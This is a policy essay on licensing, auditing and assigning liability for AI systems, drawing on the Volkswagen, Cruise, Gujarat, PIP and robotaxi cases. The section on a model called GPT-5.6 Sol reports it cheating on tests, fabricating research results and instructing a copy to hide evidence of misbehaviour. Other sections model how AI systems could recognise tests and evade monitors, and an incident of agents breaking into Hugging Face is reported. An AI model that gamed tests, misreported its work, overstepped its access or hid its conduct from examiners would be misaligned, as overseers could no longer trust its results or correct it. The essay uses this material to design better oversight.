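Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a product that behaves differently when tested. Manufacturers must certify that their cars meet US emission standards, and every car sold in the country needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software that recognised an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen admitted installing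 the software in nearly half a million US cars, Yacobucci (2015) wrote for the Congressional Research Service.

The official tests had passed these cars for years. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised the first doubts when they found high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use in 2014, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests to detect such software (The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reproduces the announcement).

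Volkswagen's software did what its makers intended, so this was still a lapse by the company. An AI model could develop the same pattern without anyone intending it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so if the scored situations look different from ordinary use, the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the scored ones. Investigators would then find no line of code that switches the good behaviour off.

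### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses results on these tasks to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

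METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In some cases, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests used to mark its work. METR's estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts in which it cheated.

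| How METR scores cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

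How a licensing authority should score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A test of whether a system can do a job properly should count cheating as failure, since a renewal AI that fakes a laboratory result has not done the job. But when the test is meant to show how dangerous a system could be, counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate its abilities, because a model that breaks into the marking software has shown a skill the authority would want to know about.

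The cheating does not prove that Sol behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. Much of it was overt, and METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. Other findings are closer to deception. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, as quoted by R&D World.

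METR found it reassuring that this behaviour was so visible, because monitoring that catches ordinary cheating would probably catch worse tendencies too. It would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to evade detection. This is a sensible reading, but it means that an authority cannot tell from a clean record alone whether a model is honest or hides its misconduct well. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, which raises the separate problem of an auditor's independence.

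### Why an examination of competence cannot settle integrity

To pass an examination, a system has to work out what the examiner wants, and the same ability helps it recognise when good behaviour will be rewarded. For example, a renewal AI that can infer from scattered notes that a patient is pregnant may also infer from an unusually tidy record that the patient is invented. Recognising a test is a lapse only if the system behaves differently as a result.

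Suppose that a renewal AI always asks about side effects when it recognises a test, but otherwise skips the question in 5 per cent of cases and records that the patient reported none. If it recognises each test case with probability *q*, its chance of skipping the question in any one case is 0.05(1 − *q*). The chance that an examination of *n* independent cases catches it at least once is

1 − [1 − 0.05(1 − *q*)]^*n*

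An examiner using 300 test cases has about a 78 per cent chance of catching a system that recognises 90 per cent of them as tests, but only about a 14 per cent chance of catching one that recognises 99 per cent. Both systems behave the same way in real clinics, and the second is harder to catch only because it recognises more of the test cases. Adding cases would help if the system judged each one separately, but it would help much less if all the cases shared a clue, such as the layout of the records, because the system could then recognise them all.

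A deceptive system could pass the same examination as an honest one, so a pass hardly helps to tell them apart. Examinations for people have a similar limit. For example, Papadakis and colleagues found that doctors' licensing scores did not help predict whether a board would later discipline them.

### Checks that the system does not expect

If the system cannot recognise the test, 60 cases are enough to catch the same 5 per cent fault about 95 per cent of the time. This is a strong argument for unannounced checks. An authority could send invented patients through the live renewal service, then give the system the same cases in an announced examination. Using the same cases matters because real requests may be harder than examination questions, in which case a worse result in the clinic would show incompetence rather than different conduct.

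Such checks are hard to arrange because a service like Doctronic's verifies identities and compares requests with pharmacy records. The authority would need convincing records for fictional patients, and the records network would have to cooperate without warning the company. A simpler method is to let the system serve real patients and choose afterwards which conversations to inspect. The system then cannot identify in advance which conversations will be inspected, but the inspectors still need complete logs.

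### Disclosure, logs and insiders

The Cruise case shows how to write a useful duty of disclosure. At the DMV meeting, Cruise relied on a video and on officials' questions, and Cruise and the DMV still disagree about what appeared on the screen. NHTSA asked on its form for a written description of events before, during and after the crash, so anyone could see that Cruise had left something out. Licence holders should therefore report serious failures in writing, by a fixed deadline, and correct the report when they learn more.

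The duty should also cover omissions that nobody can prove were deliberate. The California Public Utilities Commission took the position in *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) that a company can break the rule against misleading the commission by omitting essential facts, even unintentionally. This is harsh on honest mistakes, but a rule that required proof of intent would have been of little use against Cruise in the months when its own lawyers had found no such proof. For an AI developer, the equivalent duty would cover every test run, including the failures, so that it could not submit only the best of twenty attempts.

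Preserved logs let an authority check what a company reports. Exponent used data from the Cruise car to reconstruct the crash to within fractions of a second. Cruise's records of its dealings with regulators were much worse. A forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had played to the DMV, and a database could show which employees had opened the database but not which photographs they had viewed. A licence could require the holder to keep copies of everything it shows the authority and deposit them where the holder cannot alter them.

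For some AI models, the log can include the model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought". METR praised OpenAI for not training its model to avoid writing particular things there. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may keep cheating but stop mentioning it, which would make the log much less useful. An authority might therefore want to forbid this kind of training.

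Insiders can reveal what is missing from the logs. More than 100 Cruise employees had the information about the dragging, yet the DMV learned of it from another agency. If each of 100 employees independently had a 1 per cent chance of telling the regulator, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Raising each employee's chance to 3 per cent, for example by protecting whistleblowers from dismissal, would raise the total to 95 per cent. But employees do not act independently, and many at Cruise may have assumed that their colleagues had already told the regulators. A named official whom staff could quickly ask might help with that, but legal protection would not. Legal protection would also not help if a model evaded tests without any employee knowing.

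### How large the penalty must be

A company that weighs concealment as a business decision compares the saving, *G*, with the expected penalty, *pF*, where *p* is the chance that the authority detects the concealment and *F* is the penalty if it does. Concealment is unprofitable only if *pF* > *G*, so the penalty must exceed *G*/*p*. If hiding a fault saves $10 million and the authority detects 20 per cent of such cases, the penalty must exceed $50 million.

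| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a saving of $10 million |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than $200 million |
| 20% | More than $50 million |
| 50% | More than $20 million |
| 100% | More than $10 million |

By this standard, Cruise's fines were very small. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, $2.1 million would deter only concealment worth less than about $420,000. Larger fines are subject to the limit that Shavell described for liability. A start-up with $10 million in assets cannot pay a $50 million fine, so if hiding a fault would save it nearly $10 million, only certain detection could deter it. Logs, unannounced checks and whistleblowers make detection more likely, so they can partly substitute for a large penalty, and for small companies they may be the only substitutes available.

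Suspension hurts a company more than these fines, but it can also give the company a reason to hide a fault. Suppose that reporting a fault would lead to a suspension costing $10 million, and that a company concealing it has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. If caught, it bears the same loss plus a penalty for the concealment. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the penalty exceeds $40 million. If the authority halves the cost of suspension for companies that report their own faults, the penalty need only exceed $15 million, but this leniency weakens the incentive to prevent faults.

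The calculation assumes that someone at the company compares the costs. Nobody at Cruise may have done so, if Quinn Emanuel was right to attribute the company's conduct to poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Penalties can still give such a company a reason to train staff and check its reports before sending them. The costs also fall on shareholders, while the managers who decide what to tell a regulator may be protecting their own positions. The federal agreement took into account that the employees Cruise identified as responsible no longer worked there.

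### Can fining a company correct a model?

A sanction can deter only the company, so a fine changes a model only if the developer responds by retraining, replacing or restricting it. A hospital or start-up that rents the model may be able only to stop using it, so penalising the operator alone may leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

Even a developer that responds quickly may make violations harder to detect rather than less frequent. Suppose that a renewal AI breaks a rule 40 times in every 1,000 cases and that inspectors detect half of the violations, or 20. The developer pays a fine for each one detected and retrains the model until inspectors find only 5. The model may now break the rule 10 times, with half of the violations detected, or it may still break it 40 times, with only one in eight detected. The fines fall by the same amount either way, and the developer may not know which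 has happened. METR similarly warns that continued training could make models better at evading the monitoring system.

An authority can reduce this risk by keeping some of its checks secret from the developer, so that nobody can train the model to pass them. If violations become less common on the known checks but not on the secret ones, retraining has probably taught the model to recognise the known checks. The authority should also avoid fining a developer for every violation it finds and reports, because that would give the developer a reason to look less hard. A heavy penalty for hiding violations would not have this effect.

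Some rules can be enforced without correcting the model's dispositions. If the renewal AI sometimes skips the question about side effects, a separate program can block the prescription until the transcript contains both the question and the patient's answer. This would not make the model more honest, and it works only for rules simple enough for another program to check. For those rules, a fine gives the company a good reason to install the block, and the authority can test it by trying to get a prescription without answering the question.

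## When do outside audits find what a licence holder conceals?

Logs and written reports help people find a hidden fault only if somebody outside the company compares them. Unlike an examiner, an auditor can check the company's records, procedures and staff conduct against what it told the authority. If the renewal company reports that physicians overruled its system in 1 per cent of cases, an auditor with the logs can recount the cases.

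Auditors can also miss a fraud for years or help to cover it up. Whether they expose it depends largely on who hires them and what the company lets them see.

### The steps of an audit and the levels of access

An audit of the renewal company would go roughly as follows:

1. The authority and the auditor agree on a scope, such as whether the company reported every harm it knew about last year. If the scope covers only the model, the auditor will not look at the staff who decide what to report.
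2. The company opens its documents, systems and offices to the auditor, as far as the scope requires.
3. The auditor gathers evidence, ideally from a sample that the company did not choose. For example, the auditor might draw 500 renewals from pharmacies' records and look each one up in the company's logs.
4. The auditor compares the evidence with the company's claims and with the rules, and records each mismatch as a finding.
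5. The auditor reports to the authority. The company may correct factual errors first but has no say over the conclusions.
6. The authority orders repairs, and the auditor returns to see whether the company has made them.

The second step largely determines what the auditor can find. Each row of the table adds to the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What can stay hidden |
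|---|---|---|
| Public use of the service | How the released system answers the auditor's own cases | Unfavourable test results, unreleased models, harm to other users, and misconduct by a system that recognises tests |
| Internal documents | Test reports, safety policies, incident reports and contracts | Anything staff left out of the documents, and any gap between the documents and events |
| Logs and internal systems | Whether reported figures match the raw records, and how unreleased models behave | Events that nobody logged, records that staff deleted, and what managers knew |
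| Staff | Who knew what, and what the company decided not to write down | Facts that employees don't know or are afraid to mention |

METR has worked at several of these levels. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI models, METR says it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). In this kind of review, the developer makes a case and the outsider criticises it, so the outsider may never learn of evidence that the developer left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that a later Anthropic report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including an internal survey of how staff use the company's models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence unpublished.

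Testing the systems directly can reveal faults that no document mentions. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reports that a similar exercise at OpenAI in the autumn also revealed new ones.

### The Gujarat experiment

Access helps little if the auditor has a reason to lie. The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

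Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and send a report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

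The researchers studied all 473 plants subject to these audits in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a reformed one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat measurements backchecks.
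- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at plants under the old system. About 56 per cent of their readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85 per cent as compliant, so about 29 per cent of readings were falsely reported as compliant. Auditors had apparently been inventing figures that looked unremarkable. For particulates (soot and dust), they reported 73 per cent of plants as just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it. In the backchecks, only 19 per cent were in that range and 59 per cent exceeded the limit.

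The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the reform did more than attract honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Under the reform, auditors reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

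The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For a common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre from an average of 191. The limit was 30, so a typical plant could improve by that much and still break the law. The share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and a few extremely polluted plants under the old system account for part of the estimated effect. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

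The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also expect the changes to depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors could still profit from a reputation for leniency despite the backchecks.

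### The PIP breast implants

An honest auditor can also miss a fraud by looking in the wrong place. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. European law required a certifier to approve the company's quality system, meaning its procedures for design, production and checking. As in Gujarat, the company chose and paid its own certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

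TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or have the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits and showed the inspectors paperwork that was in order. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after an unusual number of implants had ruptured. By then, surgeons had put PIP implants into roughly 300,000 women worldwide. In 2013, a French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

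A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the substitution. A company that sells 100,000 implants containing 300 grams of gel each, for example, should have invoices for 30 tonnes of approved gel. The European Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to examine business records, test devices or make unannounced visits, though they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. EU rules now require certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

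An auditor of an AI company could similarly compare its computing records with the tests it reported. The records would show any test runs the company left out, whereas documents about its testing procedure would not.

### What effective audits have in common

In both cases, the companies chose and paid their auditors. The Gujarat reform ended this arrangement and had someone check the auditors' work. In the PIP case, the certifier lacked the kinds of evidence a company could not stage, such as purchase records or the contents of an implant picked without notice. Audits also need an authority that acts on them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 per cent of the plants in the year before the experiment, so an honest report could be expensive for a polluter.

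The old Gujarat system had both rotation and the threat of losing a certificate, and these were not enough on their own. This matters for AI because the safeguards proposed for auditors are often rules about disclosure, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules are worthwhile, but auditors would still have a reason to please the client.

### How much assurance current AI audits give

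*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lead author works at AVERI, a research institute that promotes such audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including its security, its decision-making and models that only its staff use.

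The paper equates level 1 with the best current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 audits use more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The paper recommends them as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. A licensing authority should therefore not treat a clean audit of a frontier developer as proof that the company has hidden nothing.

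Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and could gain from more demand for them. That is a reason for some caution about the paper's recommendation to audit more, but little reason to doubt its admission that today's audits cannot rule out deception.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By late November both companies had signed agreements, but the terms were very different.

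The outside evaluator METR had started work at Anthropic by 15 October. Six of its employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, does narrower work and needs approval to publish.

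METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Withholding customer data protects privacy, but it would seriously handicap an audit of clinical AI, because harm to patients would show up mainly in customers' records. An authority would have to obtain those records from the clinics.

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse models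 during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes all four projects). Goodfire's role therefore seems closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

These projects are useful, and Apollo's directly targets integrity lapses by a model. But as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They therefore miss most of what a company itself might conceal. The engagements are also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns.

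The restrictions on talking to staff may be the most damaging. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Under rules like these, a Cruise employee could have told an auditor about the dragged pedestrian only with the company's knowledge.

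OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. But in October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to an assessor.

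### Who picks, pays and checks the auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, as plants did under the old Gujarat system. Both agreed to outside assessment in the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord is voluntary and did not change who chooses the evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group, while the non-profits it is negotiating with would use their own funds. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

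The evaluator METR raised about $71 million in donation commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing one client would probably not threaten its survival. That removes much of the financial pressure, but METR still needs a company's consent for access. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may not be invited back, even if the company wasn't paying it.

Nobody routinely repeats the evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the body the United States created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. Such oversight is needed because AI audits involve more material than a small team can read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers got six days on site in total. They had to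 delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), admitted that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

Backchecks would have to work differently for frontier AI than in Gujarat because frontier AI has only a handful of audits. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, a random check of 20 per cent of readings had about an 89 per cent chance of covering at least one of them (1 − 0.8^10). If each of four AI audits had a 20 per cent chance of being repeated, none would be repeated 41 per cent of the time. It would be better to repeat a random part of every audit, for example by giving a second team a sample of the same logs.

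A licensing authority could adopt much of the Gujarat reform by charging every licence holder a fee, assigning the auditors itself and paying them from those fees. For frontier models, fully random assignment would be difficult, since few organisations have the expertise and some already work with the developers. The authority could still draw from a short list of qualified auditors and exclude any with a conflict of interest. For simpler products, such as renewal systems, it should be easier to build a large enough pool of auditors.

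### Security and trade secrets

Developers have two main objections to deep access, and both have some merit. One is security, because every outsider with access to a model or its safeguards gives attackers another target. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Outside tests can also go wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two external testing partners in which a model acted outside the test's intended boundaries.

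Embedding evaluators partly answers this objection, because they can work on the developer's premises and machines without copying sensitive material elsewhere. GovAI argues that this allows deeper access under stronger security controls, but the company may be able to see which files the auditor opens. An auditor investigating possible concealment would want the authority to hold copies of the most important logs, so that some searches stay private.

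The other objection concerns trade secrets. An evaluator may work for several competitors, and details of training or computing power could be valuable to any of them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cites this risk as its reason for withholding model architecture, but says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

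Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict agreements. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, or having an AI system summarise it. The first suggestion seems sound, but the second would be risky if the developer's own model wrote the summary, since the auditor would again depend on evidence the company controls.

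Redactions are harder to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects the conclusion, but the public cannot judge whether the secrecy was justified. A licensing authority could read the full report under a duty of confidentiality and decide which redactions to allow in the public version to protect the developer's secrets from competitors.

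## Who answers for what a licensed AI system does?

Even when police or auditors know exactly what an AI system did wrong, somebody still has to answer for it. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped it but did not write a ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", as they put it in a post that The Business Journal (2025) reported. According to a police sergeant cited by Newsday (2025), officers could leave a parking ticket on any vehicle, but they could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. They told Waymo about the "glitch" and hoped the company would reprogram its cars.

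Accountability has four requirements:

1. The victim or the authority can identify a person or company responsible for the system.
2. Somebody has kept a record of what the system did.
3. The responsible party has a duty to explain what happened.
4. An authority or a court can enforce a sanction or a payment.

The San Bruno officers knew whose taxi it was and could contact the company, and the car's sensors had presumably recorded the turn. But without a ticket, Waymo had no charge to answer and no fine to pay.

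Waymo pays its parking fines, but its record suggests that small fines may do little to change its behavior. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) cites San Francisco figures showing that the company received 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, which cost it $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo received 4,131 of those tickets in 2026, nearly as many as the 4,178 it received in all of 2025. A growing fleet could explain some of the increase, but a company can also treat fines of this size as a cost of doing business.

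### California's notices to the manufacturer

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer of a self-driving car. The DMV adopted the rules in April to carry out a 2024 law and summarises them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, the notice goes to the manufacturer because a self-driving car's behaviour comes from its hardware and software together, and the manufacturer has to correct it.

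The officer writes the number plate, time, place and alleged violation on a notice and confirms that the car was driving itself. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked it for priority review because the car's driving looked dangerous. A manufacturer that misses the deadline may lose its permit, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry.

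When an officer stops the car and issues a notice, the DMV relies on the manufacturer to forward a complaint about itself, which seems careless after the Cruise case. When an officer issues a notice without stopping the car, the officer must also send the DMV a copy. Requiring officers to do this for every notice would add little work.

The table sets the California DMV rules for commercially deployed cars against the four requirements.

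| Requirement | What the rules provide | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Someone identifiable | The manufacturer that holds the permit, with a named representative | The notice goes to the company, not to a manager who could have prevented the violation |
| A record | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, in a read-only format, kept for three years | An illegal U-turn that hits nothing does not trigger this duty |
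| An explanation | The DMV can demand the causes, video, software version and corrective measures | The manufacturer must make a "good faith effort" within a "reasonable time", though the DMV can shorten the time for an imminent hazard |
| A sanction | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit | The notice carries no fine |

The DMV reviews each notice and can ask for more information. If the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the department may act on its permit, according to a DMV statement quoted in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* (Jacobs). The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once if the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information or its cars pose an imminent hazard. It barred Waymo from state freeways in November 2026 on the ground of imminent hazard (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous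 vehicles from state freeways*). After an immediate order, the manufacturer can request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

While the rules were still pending, critics complained that the 2024 law did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to report one, according to Land Line. The DMV has since dealt with the failure to report, but the consequences of the notice itself remain vague. Under the law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. That is fair, since a notice is only one officer's allegation, but it means that a single illegal U-turn will probably have no consequences, whereas a human driver would pay a fine.

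California seems to have chosen the severe but unlikely penalty of suspension over mild but certain fines. This suits software in one way, because a hundred notices for the same turn point to a fault that one update could correct in every car. However, the DMV may hesitate to suspend a service that many people use, and a fine would give it a lesser penalty to use in the meantime. In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, State Senator Dave Cortese doubts that the rules will change much about how companies operate in the short term, while Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor, expects them to force companies to improve.

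Since July, the rules have also required companies with driverless cars on the road to staff an emergency line on which police and firefighters can reach someone within 30 seconds. That person must know the car's situation and be able to stop it or have it moved. If emergency officials declare an area off limits, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. A later law, Senate Bill 1246, will add local penalties for cars that block first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency, and will require companies to provide technicians who can come to the scene. It takes effect in July 2028, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

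### The UK's authorised entity

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for a self-driving car before it reaches the road. Every approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. The entity must show that it is reputable, financially sound and competent to meet its duties. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If nobody is in that seat, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

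If such a car made an illegal U-turn, the regulator could order the entity to correct the fault, compensate anyone affected or pay a fine. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, and senior managers can be liable along with the company. Special inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, which should make companies more willing to explain what happened. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer first compensates the victim of a self-driving car, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

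On paper, the British system meets all four requirements better than California's rules do. California also requires manufacturers to show that they can pay damages, but an injured person there may still have to prove in court who was at fault. But the British system is largely untested. In June 2025, the government planned to allow small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026 and to implement the system fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the main duties of authorised entities have yet to take effect, and nobody knows how readily the regulator will use its powers.

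### Keeping a licensed human responsible

In medicine, California has chosen to keep a licensed human responsible. Assembly Bill 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars AI from independently performing licensed clinical functions. Sheppard explains that clinics and physicians' offices must also take reasonable steps to preserve the clinician's independent judgment when an AI recommendation informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in clinical functions, so a clinic could not have a receptionist prescribe tablets on a system's instructions.

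The medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law, and a licensing board can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. The law also treats companies that offer health chatbots to consumers as health care providers, but only for medical confidentiality, so it does not give them a provider's responsibility for bad advice.

Some states have gone further and banned AI therapy chatbots. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont did so in 2026, after Illinois and Nevada adopted restrictions in 2025, according to Holland & Knight. Such a ban makes responsibility simple because it leaves only human therapists, but people who cannot get one lose whatever help a chatbot might have given them.

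Legislators have often required human involvement without settling who is responsible for harm. *Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) examined 143 state bills relevant to mental-health AI introduced between January 2022 and May 2025. Forty-nine explicitly required a human to monitor, approve or participate in an essential part of the service. Only 11 allocated liability or responsibility for harm, and only 12 tied violations to professional discipline. These counts don't measure the quality of the provisions, and only 20 of the bills had become law. Still, they suggest that legislators find it easier to require human involvement than to decide what the human is responsible for.

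### The moral crumple zone

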